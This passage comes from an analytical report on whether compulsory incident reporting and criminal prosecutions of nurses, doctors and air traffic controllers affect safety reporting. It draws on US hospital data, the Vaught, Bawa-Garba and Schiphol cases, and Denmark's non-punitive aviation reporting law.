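People also tend to overestimate their own virtue. Respondents rated their own likelihood of reporting at 8.4 on average, their colleagues' at 6.3 and most people's at 5.5, but they cannot nearly all be more upright than average. Feldman and Lobel cite an earlier study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, in which more than 80% of students said they would buy a flower at a charity sale, but only 43% did. The students' prediction that about half of their peers would buy one was much closer. Feldman and Lobel's respondents expected other people to respond most strongly to large rewards, and that prediction may be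 more reliable than what they said about themselves.

### From a fraud to a drug error

Most of this evidence concerns money, but a legal duty doesn't have to involve any. A parent in Haifa who was fined for collecting a child late was arguably buying half an hour of a teacher's time. A nurse who keeps quiet under a duty that carries no fine has paid nothing, so she cannot tell herself that she has paid for her silence. The idea of a fine as a price fits hospitals better, because a hospital can compare the fine for an unreported event with the likely cost of an inspection or a lawsuit.

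The command itself could still crowd out people's motives. Frey extended the theory from rewards to rules backed by penalties, and some evidence on supervision supports him. Harry Barkema studied 116 managers at Dutch firms, using the hours they worked as a measure of effort. Managers monitored more closely by a distant parent company worked longer hours, but those monitored more closely by their firm's own chief executive worked shorter ones. Frey and Jegen suggest that managers under personal supervision feel controlled and think their superior does not recognise their competence. If the same holds for reporting, a rule from a remote legislature should do little damage to motivation by itself. The effect would depend more on whether the nurse's own manager presents the rule as a way to help protect patients or starts checking up on her.

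Reporting a colleague's crime also differs from reporting one's own error. The employee in Feldman and Lobel's story had done nothing wrong and mainly risked retaliation. The nurse who hung the lidocaine bag would have been reporting herself, and protection from retaliation by her employer would not help her if a licensing board opened a case. She also had less reason for outrage than the employee, whose company had deliberately deceived the government. Her mistake was a slip, and near misses provoke little indignation.

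If the moral force of a duty depends on how wrong people find the conduct, a legal duty should encourage reporting least for honest errors and near misses, from which organisations often have most to learn. A just culture may weaken the effect further, because managers persuade staff that an honest error is not an offence, and staff who believe this will not report out of indignation. They need another motive, such as the expectation that a report will prevent the next mistake. Legislators who want near misses reported might therefore do better to fund feedback to staff than to raise the penalty for not reporting.

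None of these experiments measured whether workers report safety incidents. The closest evidence in Frey and Jegen's survey concerns delayed flights. Robert Austin and Jody Hoffer Gittell compared airlines and found that those that tried hardest to trace each delay to a person or department were less punctual. Tracing delays so precisely had encouraged staff to blame each other and cover up problems. The most successful airline recorded delays caused by staff simply as "team delay". These were case studies of a few companies, and a delay is easier to see than a drug error, but employees faced a similar choice between admitting a problem and hiding it.

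More direct evidence has to come from hospitals and airlines, and some of it, such as a survey of US hospital leaders, concerns what people expected a law to do. Laws that differ in the protection they offer are more informative, because fear and crowding out then lead to different predictions. If a law makes reporting compulsory and guarantees that nobody can be punished for a report, fear should largely disappear, but staff are still being compelled to report. A fall in voluntary reports under such a law would suggest crowding out or paperwork, while a rise would suggest that fear had been the main obstacle, or that the duty had given staff a norm or an excuse for speaking up that they had lacked.

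## What happens to reporting in hospitals and airlines after someone is punished?

Fear is easier to study than crowding out, because a criminal conviction can increase it suddenly and on a known date. If fear of outside punishment keeps people from reporting, internal reports should fall after a well-publicised conviction. Courts have convicted a nurse in Tennessee, a doctor in England and three air traffic controllers in the Netherlands. After each case, members of the profession warned that colleagues would stop reporting, but far fewer people counted the reports to see whether they fell.

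### How blame moves down and information stops moving up

Blame tends to fall on whoever last touched the patient or the controls. Investigators can easily identify that person, whereas a case against an organisation is difficult and expensive to build, as Houtman (2009) pointed out in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code and Safety Reporting*. Houtman, who spent some 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to air traffic control, added that criminal statutes mostly describe the acts of persons and that a court cannot imprison a company.

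Hospitals' own reviews can unintentionally have the same effect. For *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025), Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues spoke to 110 people in Australia and elsewhere who review incidents or specialise in patient safety. Participants described a "learned powerlessness" about changing the wider system, which led reviewers to recommend weaker measures that needed fewer resources (retraining a nurse, for example, costs much less than hiring another).

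Each person who passes a report upwards has a reason to leave something out. A nurse who expects blame may write that the patient received the wrong drug, without mentioning that she skipped a check because the ward was short-staffed. Her supervisor, who drew up the rota, softens the account further. The risk office relies on this account and classifies the incident as minor, so executives may hear of the problem only when a relative sues. If four people in turn each pass on 80% of the important information they receive, only about 41% reaches the top.

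Managers may not notice how they affect reporting. In *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015) analysed surveys of American hospital staff and managers. The belief that staff reported errors often was most closely associated with organisational learning and feedback about errors, but some managers did not seem to recognise how much their support mattered. In *Perceptions of managerial staff on the patient safety culture*, Abraham, Meyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten managers at a South African hospital. The managers were concerned that staff reported too few adverse events, and one acknowledged that people saw the reports as punitive.

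Differences in rank can stop information from getting through even when nobody expects punishment. At Tenerife in 1977, a flight engineer asked his captain whether another jumbo jet was clear of the runway. The captain assured him that it was and continued the take-off. The two planes collided, and 583 people died.

### The nurse who reported her own error

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, died after a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet. Vaught was looking for the sedative Versed and typed "VE", not realising that the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that gave her access to more drugs, typed the same letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda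 Vaught's conviction?*

Vaught told the treatment team immediately. She later explained what she had done and thought to her employer, to investigators and to the state nursing board, according to ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*. The hospital fired her in January 2018.

Her account was unusually complete, and most of the information was lost at higher levels of the hospital. The hospital told Murphey's family about the error and settled with them in early 2018, according to EBSCO. But a Vanderbilt doctor apparently told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of bleeding and that any drug error was "hearsay", the television station WBIR reported, citing a federal investigation. The hospital also failed to make the required report of the death to the Tennessee health department, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's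 Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. The authorities learned of the error from an anonymous tip, according to RxToolKit, a company that sells medication tools to hospitals.

Inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018 and found an immediate threat to all patients, partly because the hospital's policy on high-risk drugs did not explain how to monitor people who had received them. Their findings appear in *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a report from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Vanderbilt planned to approve the missing rules on 27 November, almost a year after Murphey's death. In a public statement that Commins reproduced, the hospital attributed the error to a staff member who had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms".

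On 25 March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation. Nurses who spoke to Fortune (2022) expected their colleagues to report far fewer errors and near misses. In *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. The interviews explain well why a nurse might stay silent, but eight volunteers cannot show how many did.

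The few available counts of reports are less alarming. A year after the verdict, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic told Becker's Hospital Review that their staff were reporting more errors. But Hackensack had also made reporting easier and started rewarding staff for reporting near misses, and the pressure of Covid-19 had eased, any of which could have increased reporting. Hospitals where reporting had fallen would also have had little reason to tell a journalist.

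Pennsylvania, where hospitals must report even minor incidents, has a larger data series. The state received 288,882 reports in 2021 (Kepner and Jones, 2022, *Patient safety trends in 2021*). The total fell by 11% to 256,679 in 2022, the year of the verdict, even though reports of serious events rose (*Patient safety trends in 2022*, 2023). The total recovered to 287,997 in 2023 (Kepner and Jones, 2024, *Patient Safety Trends in 2023*).

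The dip is consistent with fear of punishment, since staff can leave a minor incident unreported more easily than a death, but overworked staff would also skip minor incidents first. The 2022 total includes almost three months before the verdict, and the trial took place in another state. If the verdict did reduce reporting in Pennsylvania, the annual totals had largely recovered by the following year.

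### The doctor and her reflections

Jack Adcock, aged six, died at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. In November 2015, a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter. A tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, went to court to have her struck off instead, and won in January 2018. She successfully appealed that decision in August.

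Doctors in Britain write reflections on their own mistakes as part of their training and appraisal. The prosecution of Bawa-Garba did not use her reflections as evidence, although her appraiser's notes formed part of his witness statement, according to Capsticks' *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* (2018). Many doctors believed her reflections had been used against her and feared that a court could use theirs in the same way. In the GPonline poll of 400 family doctors behind the 70% figure, 58% had changed how they recorded their reflections.

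Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that the GMC had asked the government to consider giving reflections legal protection. The GMC also promised not to demand them in its own proceedings, but MDDUS warned doctors in *Reflective practice* that reflections could still be disclosed in a civil lawsuit.

Researchers at University College London happened to be surveying doctors about their professional behaviour throughout the dispute. *Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021) compared 253 doctors who answered before the GMC's court victory, 149 who answered between the two rulings and 71 who answered after the second. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the GMC's disciplinary procedures produced fair outcomes was 1.1 points lower in the second group than in the first, and half a point lower in the third group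 than in the first. Doctors' intentions to raise concerns and to reflect on their practice did not differ significantly between the groups.

The two surveys' findings are compatible, because a doctor can think carefully about a mistake and still write less of it down. The university study is stronger because it had a baseline and asked about more than the case itself. Its weakness is that it compared different doctors at each stage. 74% of the first group had trained in the UK, compared with 38% of the last, and the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. They also began in September 2017, nearly two years after the conviction, so they could measure only the effect of the later fight over her licence. Neither survey counted incident reports.

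### The controllers at Schiphol

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, a Delta Air Lines crew began their take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead, and stopped in time. A trainee controller had cleared them for take-off because he thought, from the 747's position on his radar screen, that it had finished crossing. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an account of the legal case, describes several conditions that contributed to his mistake: the assistant controller who gave him the tow's position had no radar screen, the labels on a new control panel were ambiguous, and his coach was also acting as the tower's supervisor. The air traffic control organisation investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about the system.

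About two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control dangerously. The first court acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. In November 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. It treated the case as an infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame, so the prosecutor did not have to prove blame. The ruling probably worried other controllers more than the small fines did, because it implied that an honest mistake was enough for a conviction.

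Controllers' incident reports fell by 50% during the proceedings, according to the same account. Dekker also describes this fall, and Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, cited the figure when it argued against unwarranted prosecutions. These accounts may all repeat one estimate.

Houtman tracked the controllers' reports from 1999 onward and found that reports of both severe and less severe incidents fell in 2001. He attributed the drop to the sentencing, but the final judgment came a year later, so the charges or the first trial are more likely causes. This is the best numerical evidence from the three cases, but it compares 2001 with only two earlier years, and nobody separately measured how many incidents had occurred.

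Two Dutch airlines told Houtman that reporting had not fallen after their accidents led to judicial investigations, one of which ended in a prosecution. One airline showed him figures that rose after a campaign to encourage reports, but conceded that the campaign might have hidden an effect. Houtman suggested that alarm might spread faster among controllers, who talk to many colleagues during a shift, than among pilots, who spend a shift with one.

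The damage at Schiphol was apparently not permanent. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), controllers there now dare to be open about errors.

### How much of the fear is fear of the courts?

Nurses already feared individual blame before Vaught's conviction, as Paradiso (2022) noted in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite an earlier survey of nurses in Washington State, conducted after a nurse died by suicide following a fatal drug error. Half of the nurses surveyed thought an error would be held against them, and nearly a third hesitated to report because of punitive measures and senior managers' reactions.

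*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* surveyed 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and its results allow a rough comparison of different fears. Of these nurses, 52% said they feared "judicial issues". The same number said they would rather not report an error than face their manager's reaction, and the same number would rather not report one than look incompetent to colleagues. More, 62%, thought they could lose their professional registration because of a report.

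Houtman interviewed pilots and controllers, some of whom had been through a judicial investigation. They seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting, and they also mentioned shame and the trouble of filing a report. His conclusion that judicial investigations reduce reporting therefore rests mainly on people's sense of threat. Such prosecutions are rare, while nurses see their managers every day, so managers' reactions may affect reporting more. A conviction probably does most harm to reporting where staff already distrust their employer, because it confirms their suspicions.

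### The case for prosecuting

Families and prosecutors object that immunity would let professionals hide negligence. Dutch prosecutors told Houtman that a pilot who breaks the rules and endangers people is no different from a bus driver who does so. Relatives in the Netherlands can ask a court to overrule a decision not to prosecute, and have done so after accidents. In the United States, Relias Media's *Nurse's Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations* advised hospitals to tell nurses how extreme the circumstances of Vaught's case were. Vaught had overridden a safeguard, failed to notice that the drug was a powder when Versed is a liquid, and left Murphey before the scan.

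Vanderbilt's conduct supports the families' suspicion that hospitals conceal errors when they can, but it gives less support to prosecuting nurses. The inspection exposed the hospital's failings months before Vaught's arrest, and prosecutors then charged the person who had disclosed the most. In Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error*, patient advocate Martin Hatlie said that the prosecution was wrong and that too little information about the death had reached other hospitals.

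Kentucky responded in March 2024 by giving health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause at work, with exceptions that include wilful and malicious acts. Because the immunity covers the error rather than the report, it removes one reason for silence but doesn't reward speaking up. Families could fairly object that workers don't have to do anything in return. A law that protected what staff disclose and penalised concealment would address more of that objection.

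### Was a reporting duty to blame?

None of these prosecutions seems to have depended on a report that the law required. Vanderbilt did not report the error as required, and a tip exposed it. Jack Adcock's family knew that he had died in hospital. At Schiphol, the Delta crew had seen the other aircraft, and the air traffic control organisation had published its findings long before the prosecutor brought charges.

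The Dutch evidence is the most useful here because Houtman describes the older reporting system as voluntary. Controllers evidently became afraid without a legal duty to report, so the fall in their reports cannot count as evidence against such duties. But a duty could expose more people to the same risk, since regulators can learn of errors that no outsider would otherwise have noticed.

European law had made reporting compulsory by the time Houtman wrote, but pilots and controllers still left incidents out. Some did not know everything the rules required. Pilots and controllers tended to report what a flight recorder or radar system would have revealed anyway, and to keep quiet when they thought nobody else had noticed. If fear has this effect under a compulsory system, the regulator may receive many reports and still miss the incidents that only the person involved could have described.

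## Did US state reporting laws reduce reporting inside hospitals?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advised the US government on health, argued in *To Err Is Human* that preventable harm in hospitals was a leading cause of death. It proposed requiring hospitals to tell their state about errors that killed or seriously harmed a patient, and letting them report near misses and lesser errors voluntarily. The institute wanted reporting both to hold hospitals accountable and to help them learn, according to a chapter in the nursing handbook *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), edited by Hughes.

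States adopted mandatory reporting one by one. *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders* (2005) puts the number of states requiring it at 21 in October 2003, and HHS OIG counted 26 states and the District of Columbia in October 2018. State rules on public disclosure varied. In the early 2000s, Massachusetts and Colorado released some information about reported errors to the public, Pennsylvania and Florida kept it confidential, and Georgia and Texas did not require reports, according to HealthDay's *Many Hospital Execs Oppose Mandatory Error Reporting* (2005).

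These differences should help separate the possible effects of a legal duty to report. If staff mainly fear exposure, they should report less to their own hospitals in Massachusetts than in Pennsylvania. If being compelled to report weakens their own motive to report, they should report less in both states than in Georgia. But the best-known evidence consists of executives' opinions, counts of reports that hospitals sent to states, and reviews of patients' charts, and only the chart reviews come close to measuring what staff do.

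### Pennsylvania's duty on workers

Pennsylvania went further than the Institute of Medicine had proposed. Its *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002) covers near misses as well as serious harm, and it obliges workers to report internally as well as obliging hospitals to report to the state. It works as follows:

1. A health worker who reasonably believes that something reportable has happened must tell the hospital within 24 hours, unless she knows that someone else already has. The hospital must run a reporting system that is open day and night.
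2. The hospital's patient safety officer makes sure that someone investigates every report. A committee that includes two local residents with no ties to the hospital reviews the results.
3. The hospital classifies the event. A "serious event" kills a patient or causes an unanticipated injury that needs extra care. An "incident" could have injured the patient but did not.
4. The hospital reports both kinds to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent agency that studies them and advises hospitals. It must also report a serious event to the state health department, its regulator, within 24 hours of confirming it, and write to the patient within seven days.
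5. A worker who has reported a serious event internally may also report it anonymously to the Authority.

The Act forbids hospitals to retaliate against anyone for reporting, and generally keeps the reports out of civil lawsuits. But a hospital may still discipline a nurse for poor performance, and the state department that licenses health workers may use a serious event report in disciplinary proceedings against her. If a licensed worker involved in a serious event fails to report it, the hospital must inform her licensing board. A hospital that fails to report a serious event faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, ten times California's maximum.

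Like a nurse in Denmark, a nurse in Pennsylvania can therefore say that she had no choice but to report. She also has much less to fear from reporting a near miss than from reporting serious harm, because near-miss reports go to an agency that has no power over her licence. The difference is greater for her managers, since classifying an event as serious brings in the regulator and means writing to the patient. Hospitals applied the definitions inconsistently. In 2015 the Authority and the health department introduced 28 guiding principles to make classification more uniform, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026).

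Pennsylvania's facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, 96% of them about incidents (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). A legal duty can therefore coexist with a very large number of near-miss reports, but this does not prove that staff are candid. Near misses can be 300 times as frequent as adverse events, according to an estimate in the nursing handbook, yet Pennsylvania received only 24 incident reports for each serious event report.

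The trend is also hard to interpret. Total reports rose by 3.6% between 2024 and 2025, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell slightly, to 32.0 reports per 1,000 patient days. Kepner and Jones warn that such changes may come from variation in reporting. The state's database also cannot show what staff did before the law, because it holds only reports made under it. Mandatory reporting to the Patient Safety Authority began on 28 June 2004, according to its *Reporting Requirements*.

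Workers rarely use the anonymous route, and the Authority received seven such reports in 2025. This may be because few workers think their hospital is hiding serious events. Workers may also fear being identified, because the Authority must tell the hospital whenever it receives an anonymous report, and in a small unit the manager could probably guess who sent it.

### What hospital executives expected

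In 2002 and 2003 Joel Weissman, a health policy researcher in Boston, and his colleagues surveyed hospital executives in the six states mentioned above: two with public reporting, two with confidential reporting and two with no duty. They approached 320 randomly selected hospitals and received answers from 203. Their paper appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2005, and *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders* summarises the main results:

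- 69% of executives thought that a compulsory, non-confidential state system would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system.
- 79% thought that it would encourage lawsuits.
- 73% thought that it would do nothing for patient safety or would harm it.

The question was about a system that is both compulsory and public, so the 69% doesn't show what executives thought of compulsory reporting in general. An executive who feared publicity might have had no objection to Pennsylvania's law.

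In the states with public reporting, 22% of executives were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Weissman told HealthDay that "familiarity with these laws breeds acceptance". He added that hospitals which had become more open about errors had seen fewer lawsuits and lower payouts. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the survey was done only once, so it can't show whether attitudes changed after the laws passed. Legislators may have found it easier to pass public reporting laws where hospitals were already less hostile to them.

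Executives in states with confidential reporting systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than those in states with public ones, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. This suggests that confidentiality affected what executives would pass on to the state, but it doesn't show whether a nurse would have written a report in the first place.

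The survey measured opinions, and the executives had an interest in the answer, since more than 80% of them wanted the names of hospitals and staff kept confidential. They also seem to have overestimated their compliance. Given hypothetical cases, more than 90% said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state. The health department's inspector general later examined harm in a sample of patients discharged in October 2018 and found eight events that hospitals knew about and had to report to their state. Hospitals had reported one. Of the other seven, two had contributed to a patient's death and two had caused permanent harm.

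Like the students at the flower sale, the executives could still have been right about other people, but they were far removed from daily work on the ward. The 69% figure is good evidence that executives were worried but weak evidence that nurses reported less.

### Two systems side by side in Massachusetts

Massachusetts hospitals have had to report serious incidents to two agencies since 1986. Reports to the state health department are open to the public, though hard to obtain in practice. Reports to a division of the medical licensing board are strictly confidential and cannot be used in court. Comparing the two sets would show how far publicity deters hospitals from reporting, but *Holding Hospitals Accountable for Improved Patient Safety* (2008) analysed only the confidential reports. It did not establish whether hospitals reported their more sensitive incidents only to the board.

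The study does show that confidentiality was not enough to make hospitals report. In August 2003, seventeen years after the system began, so many hospitals were neglecting it that the board wrote to tell them they were failing to comply with the law. The 94 acute care hospitals had filed 223 reports in the baseline year. They filed 544 the next year and 552 the year after, but even then only about two-thirds of hospitals reported anything. The study suggests that reporting was expensive, feedback was slow or unhelpful, physicians had not accepted the system, and hospitals faced no real consequences for not reporting. Physicians also distrusted the system because the board that collected the reports could take away their licences.

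The authors could not rule out a real increase in incidents, but saw no reason why a stern letter would have caused one. Board members also visited hospitals, and the division began communicating with them more, so encouragement may have contributed as much as pressure to the rise in reports. There was no comparison group.

Reports of deaths also became somewhat more useful. The share that included a plan to prevent a recurrence rose from 34% to 47% over the three years, while the share for non-fatal incidents hardly changed. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has argued that people who are forced to report may leave out details. That did not happen here, at least by this crude measure, though hospitals rather than nurses decide what goes into these plans.

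The Massachusetts figures are weak evidence about internal reporting. The hospitals averaged about six reports a year to the board after the letter, while Pennsylvania hospitals, which must also report near misses, averaged roughly 1,500 each in 2025. A Massachusetts hospital could have gone from two reports to six by forwarding four already in its files, without any change in what nurses wrote.

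### Did hospitals hide harm or fail to see it?

The health department's inspector general published two studies in 2012 that began with a review of the records of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The reviewers identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event internally, and received answers about 293.

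HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 40 of the 293 harm events (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Of the 40 reported events, 28 led to an investigation and only five to a change in policy.

The companion study checked whether hospitals had reported the same events to state systems. Of these events, states required hospitals to report an estimated 12%, and hospitals reported 1%. Nearly all the reportable events that hospitals did not report to a state were also missing from their internal records, so HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify harm rather than suppressing reports of it.

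That is convincing about risk managers, who cannot forward or suppress a report that nobody wrote, but less so about nurses and doctors. An event that a nurse was too frightened to report is missing from the records, just like one she never noticed. Some of the missing events required life-sustaining treatment, so staff knew that the patient was in trouble. They may have attributed it to the illness, or they may have preferred not to report it.

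The inspector general asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported. For 62% of all the events, administrators thought that staff had not seen them as reportable, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake, or because the harm was minor or an expected side effect. Staff usually did report events like another 25%, and administrators could not say why they had not reported these. The listed reasons do not include fear, but administrators were explaining, about two years later, why other people had stayed silent, and staff who were afraid were unlikely to have told them. If fear played a part, it was most likely in the unexplained 25%.

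One of the reasons fits the crowding-out theory. For 9% of the events, administrators said the reason was that the event was not on the hospital's list of events that staff had to report. Staff may have treated the list as the limit of their responsibility, though they might not have reported these events without a list either. The inspector general still recommended that federal agencies draw up a list to teach hospitals which harms to look out for, and make clear that hospitals would not have to report the listed events to anyone outside.

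In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals missed about half of harm events, compared with 86% in the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the newer one also counts events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Because there were more known events to follow, the inspector general could better examine whether hospitals reported them externally, and found failures there too. Besides the seven known events that hospitals did not report to states, they did not report five of nine infections as a federal programme required. Confusion about the rules was a likely cause, as with the misclassified bowel infection, and some hospitals could not establish whether they had reported an event. The 2012 conclusion therefore no longer covers the whole problem, because hospitals now also fail to report harm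 that they know about. However, the sample is small, and the failures look more like confusion than concealment.

### Weak systems in every state

Hospitals gave staff many reasons not to report that had nothing to do with state law. Between September 2005 and January 2006, Farley, Haviland and colleagues (2008), in *Adverse-event-reporting practices by US hospitals*, surveyed risk managers at 1,652 hospitals, 81% of those they approached. Only 32% of the hospitals both allowed everyone to report anonymously and always protected the identity of those who gave their names. Only 13% received at least some reports from physicians and at least some from other non-nursing staff, such as pharmacists and technicians. About a fifth circulated summaries of the reports promptly. The risk managers were describing systems they ran themselves, so the true position may have been worse.

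Farley and colleagues found that hospitals with a patient safety programme were more likely to offer reporters both anonymity and privacy, as were those with fully computerised systems. The researchers also considered size, ownership, accreditation, teaching status and rural location, but not whether the state had a reporting law. A repeat survey in 2009 found some improvement, though most systems still fell short, according to AHRQ PSNet's *How event reporting by US hospitals has changed from 2005 to 2009* (2014). By then, more states were collecting reports and Congress had passed a 2005 law to protect certain safety records, so the effect of state duties cannot be determined from a national average.

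### What can be said about cause

The inspector general's figures allow a rough test of whether state reporting duties explain why hospital staff don't report harm internally. About 40% of the harm events, or roughly 116 of the 293, happened in states with no reporting system. Staff reported 40 events internally, and at least four of those were in states that required hospitals to report them. Even if the other 36 had all happened in states with no system, staff there would have reported only 31% of the harm events. State duties therefore cannot be the main reason staff don't report harm.

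State reporting laws could still have somewhat reduced or increased internal reporting. Staff had internally reported 4 of the 35 events that states required hospitals to report (11%) and 36 of the other 258 (14%). The difference is small, and severity probably does not explain it, because the inspector general found no significant difference in internal reporting between temporary and more serious harm. In Pennsylvania, where the law obliges workers themselves to report, staff had internally reported 3 of the 21 reportable events (14%, the same as the national figure). All three also reached the state, but the one internally reported event among the 14 in other states did not.

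These numbers don't support the executives' fear of a large chilling effect, but they are far too small to rule out a moderate one. With only 35 events, chance could have produced a result like this even if the duty had cut internal reporting by half or raised it by half. The other 258 events are also an imperfect comparison, because many took place in states that had reporting systems, and a nurse who has become nervous about reporting may stay quiet about events that the duty doesn't cover. In Pennsylvania, a personal duty to report, with protection from retaliation, did not transform reporting as some had hoped. Four years after compulsory reporting began, staff were still leaving most harm unreported, probably because the duty covers only what they believe has gone wrong and they didn't recognise the harm.

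Comparisons between states have another weakness. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires every participating hospital to track errors and harm, so even a hospital in Georgia was always under some outside pressure to collect reports. A state law only adds to that pressure. The inspector general's chart reviews from 2008 and 2018 cannot be used to compare reporting before and after any one state's law, because the national samples contain too few events in each state.

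Recent state counts cannot substitute for this. Utah officials signed up more than 130 new users and expanded the network of reporting facilities by 43%, according to the Utah Patient Safety Surveillance and Improvement Program's *Annual Utah patient safety report* (2026), so any rise in the state's reports will partly reflect that recruitment. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's House of Representatives voted for a study of reported safety events, with recommendations for reducing the number of reportable events, according to BillSponsor's *Pennsylvania House Resolution 203*. If legislators judge success by a fall in reports, hospitals could achieve it by discouraging staff from reporting.

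## What happened when Denmark made reporting compulsory and free of sanctions?

Pennsylvania requires health workers to report, but the state can use some of their reports to discipline them. Denmark passed two laws that require people to report and protect them from being punished because of the report, one for aviation in 2001 and one for hospitals in 2003. Reporting under these laws helps show whether fear of punishment or compulsion does more to discourage people from reporting.

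### Immunity for pilots and controllers

By 2000, people throughout Danish aviation worried that air traffic controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), controllers feared sanctions, particularly when the mistake was partly their own. The article draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case.

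The transport minister introduced a bill that December. The bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 2000), argues in its explanatory notes that a penalty for not reporting would not be enough. Often only the pilot knows about a mistake, so he runs almost no risk that someone else will reveal his failure to report it.

The notes also record that journalists obtained one airline's reports under freedom of information law in the autumn of 1997. Pilots at Danish airlines filed 356 reports in 1996, 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. The aviation authority attributed the whole fall to fear of publicity, but pilots had probably begun to report less before the journalists obtained the reports. At the 1996 rate, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by the end of August 1997, more than they filed in that whole year. Publicity is a better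 explanation for the decline in 1998 and 1999.

Parliament passed the law in May 2001, and it took effect in August. It requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report a long list of irregularities. Anyone who fails to report can face a fine or up to four months in prison. A person who reports within 72 hours is immune from punishment under aviation law for the mistake itself, and an official who leaks a report commits an offence.

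If a controller lets two aircraft get too close and one of the pilots reports it, the controller still gets immunity if he reports it too, whoever reports first. If he says nothing, he risks punishment for both the mistake and his silence. Unlike a health worker in Kentucky, he has to disclose his mistake to get immunity.

The immunity has large gaps. It does not cover accidents, flying drunk or flying without a licence. The notes also exclude events that created a concrete danger of an accident, so the immunity might not have protected the controllers at Schiphol. The sources disagree about gross negligence. According to the notes, it is covered if no accident or concrete danger followed, but according to SKYbrary, the law gives no immunity for it. Most of the offences covered would have brought fines of only 1,500 to 3,000 kroner, so Danish pilots were probably avoiding embarrassment and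 trouble at work as much as the fines.

The law could not remove every consequence at work. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. They give managers the reporter's name only if the report reveals gross negligence, substance abuse or a decline in the controller's skills. Naviair may then retrain the controller or withdraw their certification, but not as a punishment. That distinction may not reassure a controller who expects to lose the right to work.

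### Did reports really rise 65-fold?

Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from GAIN, an international network of airlines, regulators and air traffic organisations, cites these figures from Nørbjerg.

Most of this increase reflects a wider definition of what controllers should report. According to the same account, they reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, up from 15, so the earlier year's reports apparently all concerned that kind of event. Reports of these losses roughly tripled. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, although the counts alone cannot show how much of the rise came from greater willingness to report and how much from more incidents.

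Other branches of aviation also reported more. Denmark told ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that it had received 3,617 reports in 2002 and that reports about flights had risen by more than 75% (*Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation*, 2003).

The duty and the immunity came with other changes, any of which might have increased reporting by itself. The authority planned to replace more than 20 reporting forms with four. Naviair set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report from any computer, and told them what it had concluded from each report. Twice a year it briefed them in groups, replaying radar recordings where it could.

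Secrecy also limited what the public could learn. SF, a party on the parliamentary committee, insisted on structured public summaries at least every six months, even if the industry or the authority found them inconvenient, according to Folketinget's record of the debate. The law required the authority to publish statistics twice a year, GAIN reports. Passengers can therefore follow general trends but cannot find out what happened on their own flight.

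### From the ward to the national database

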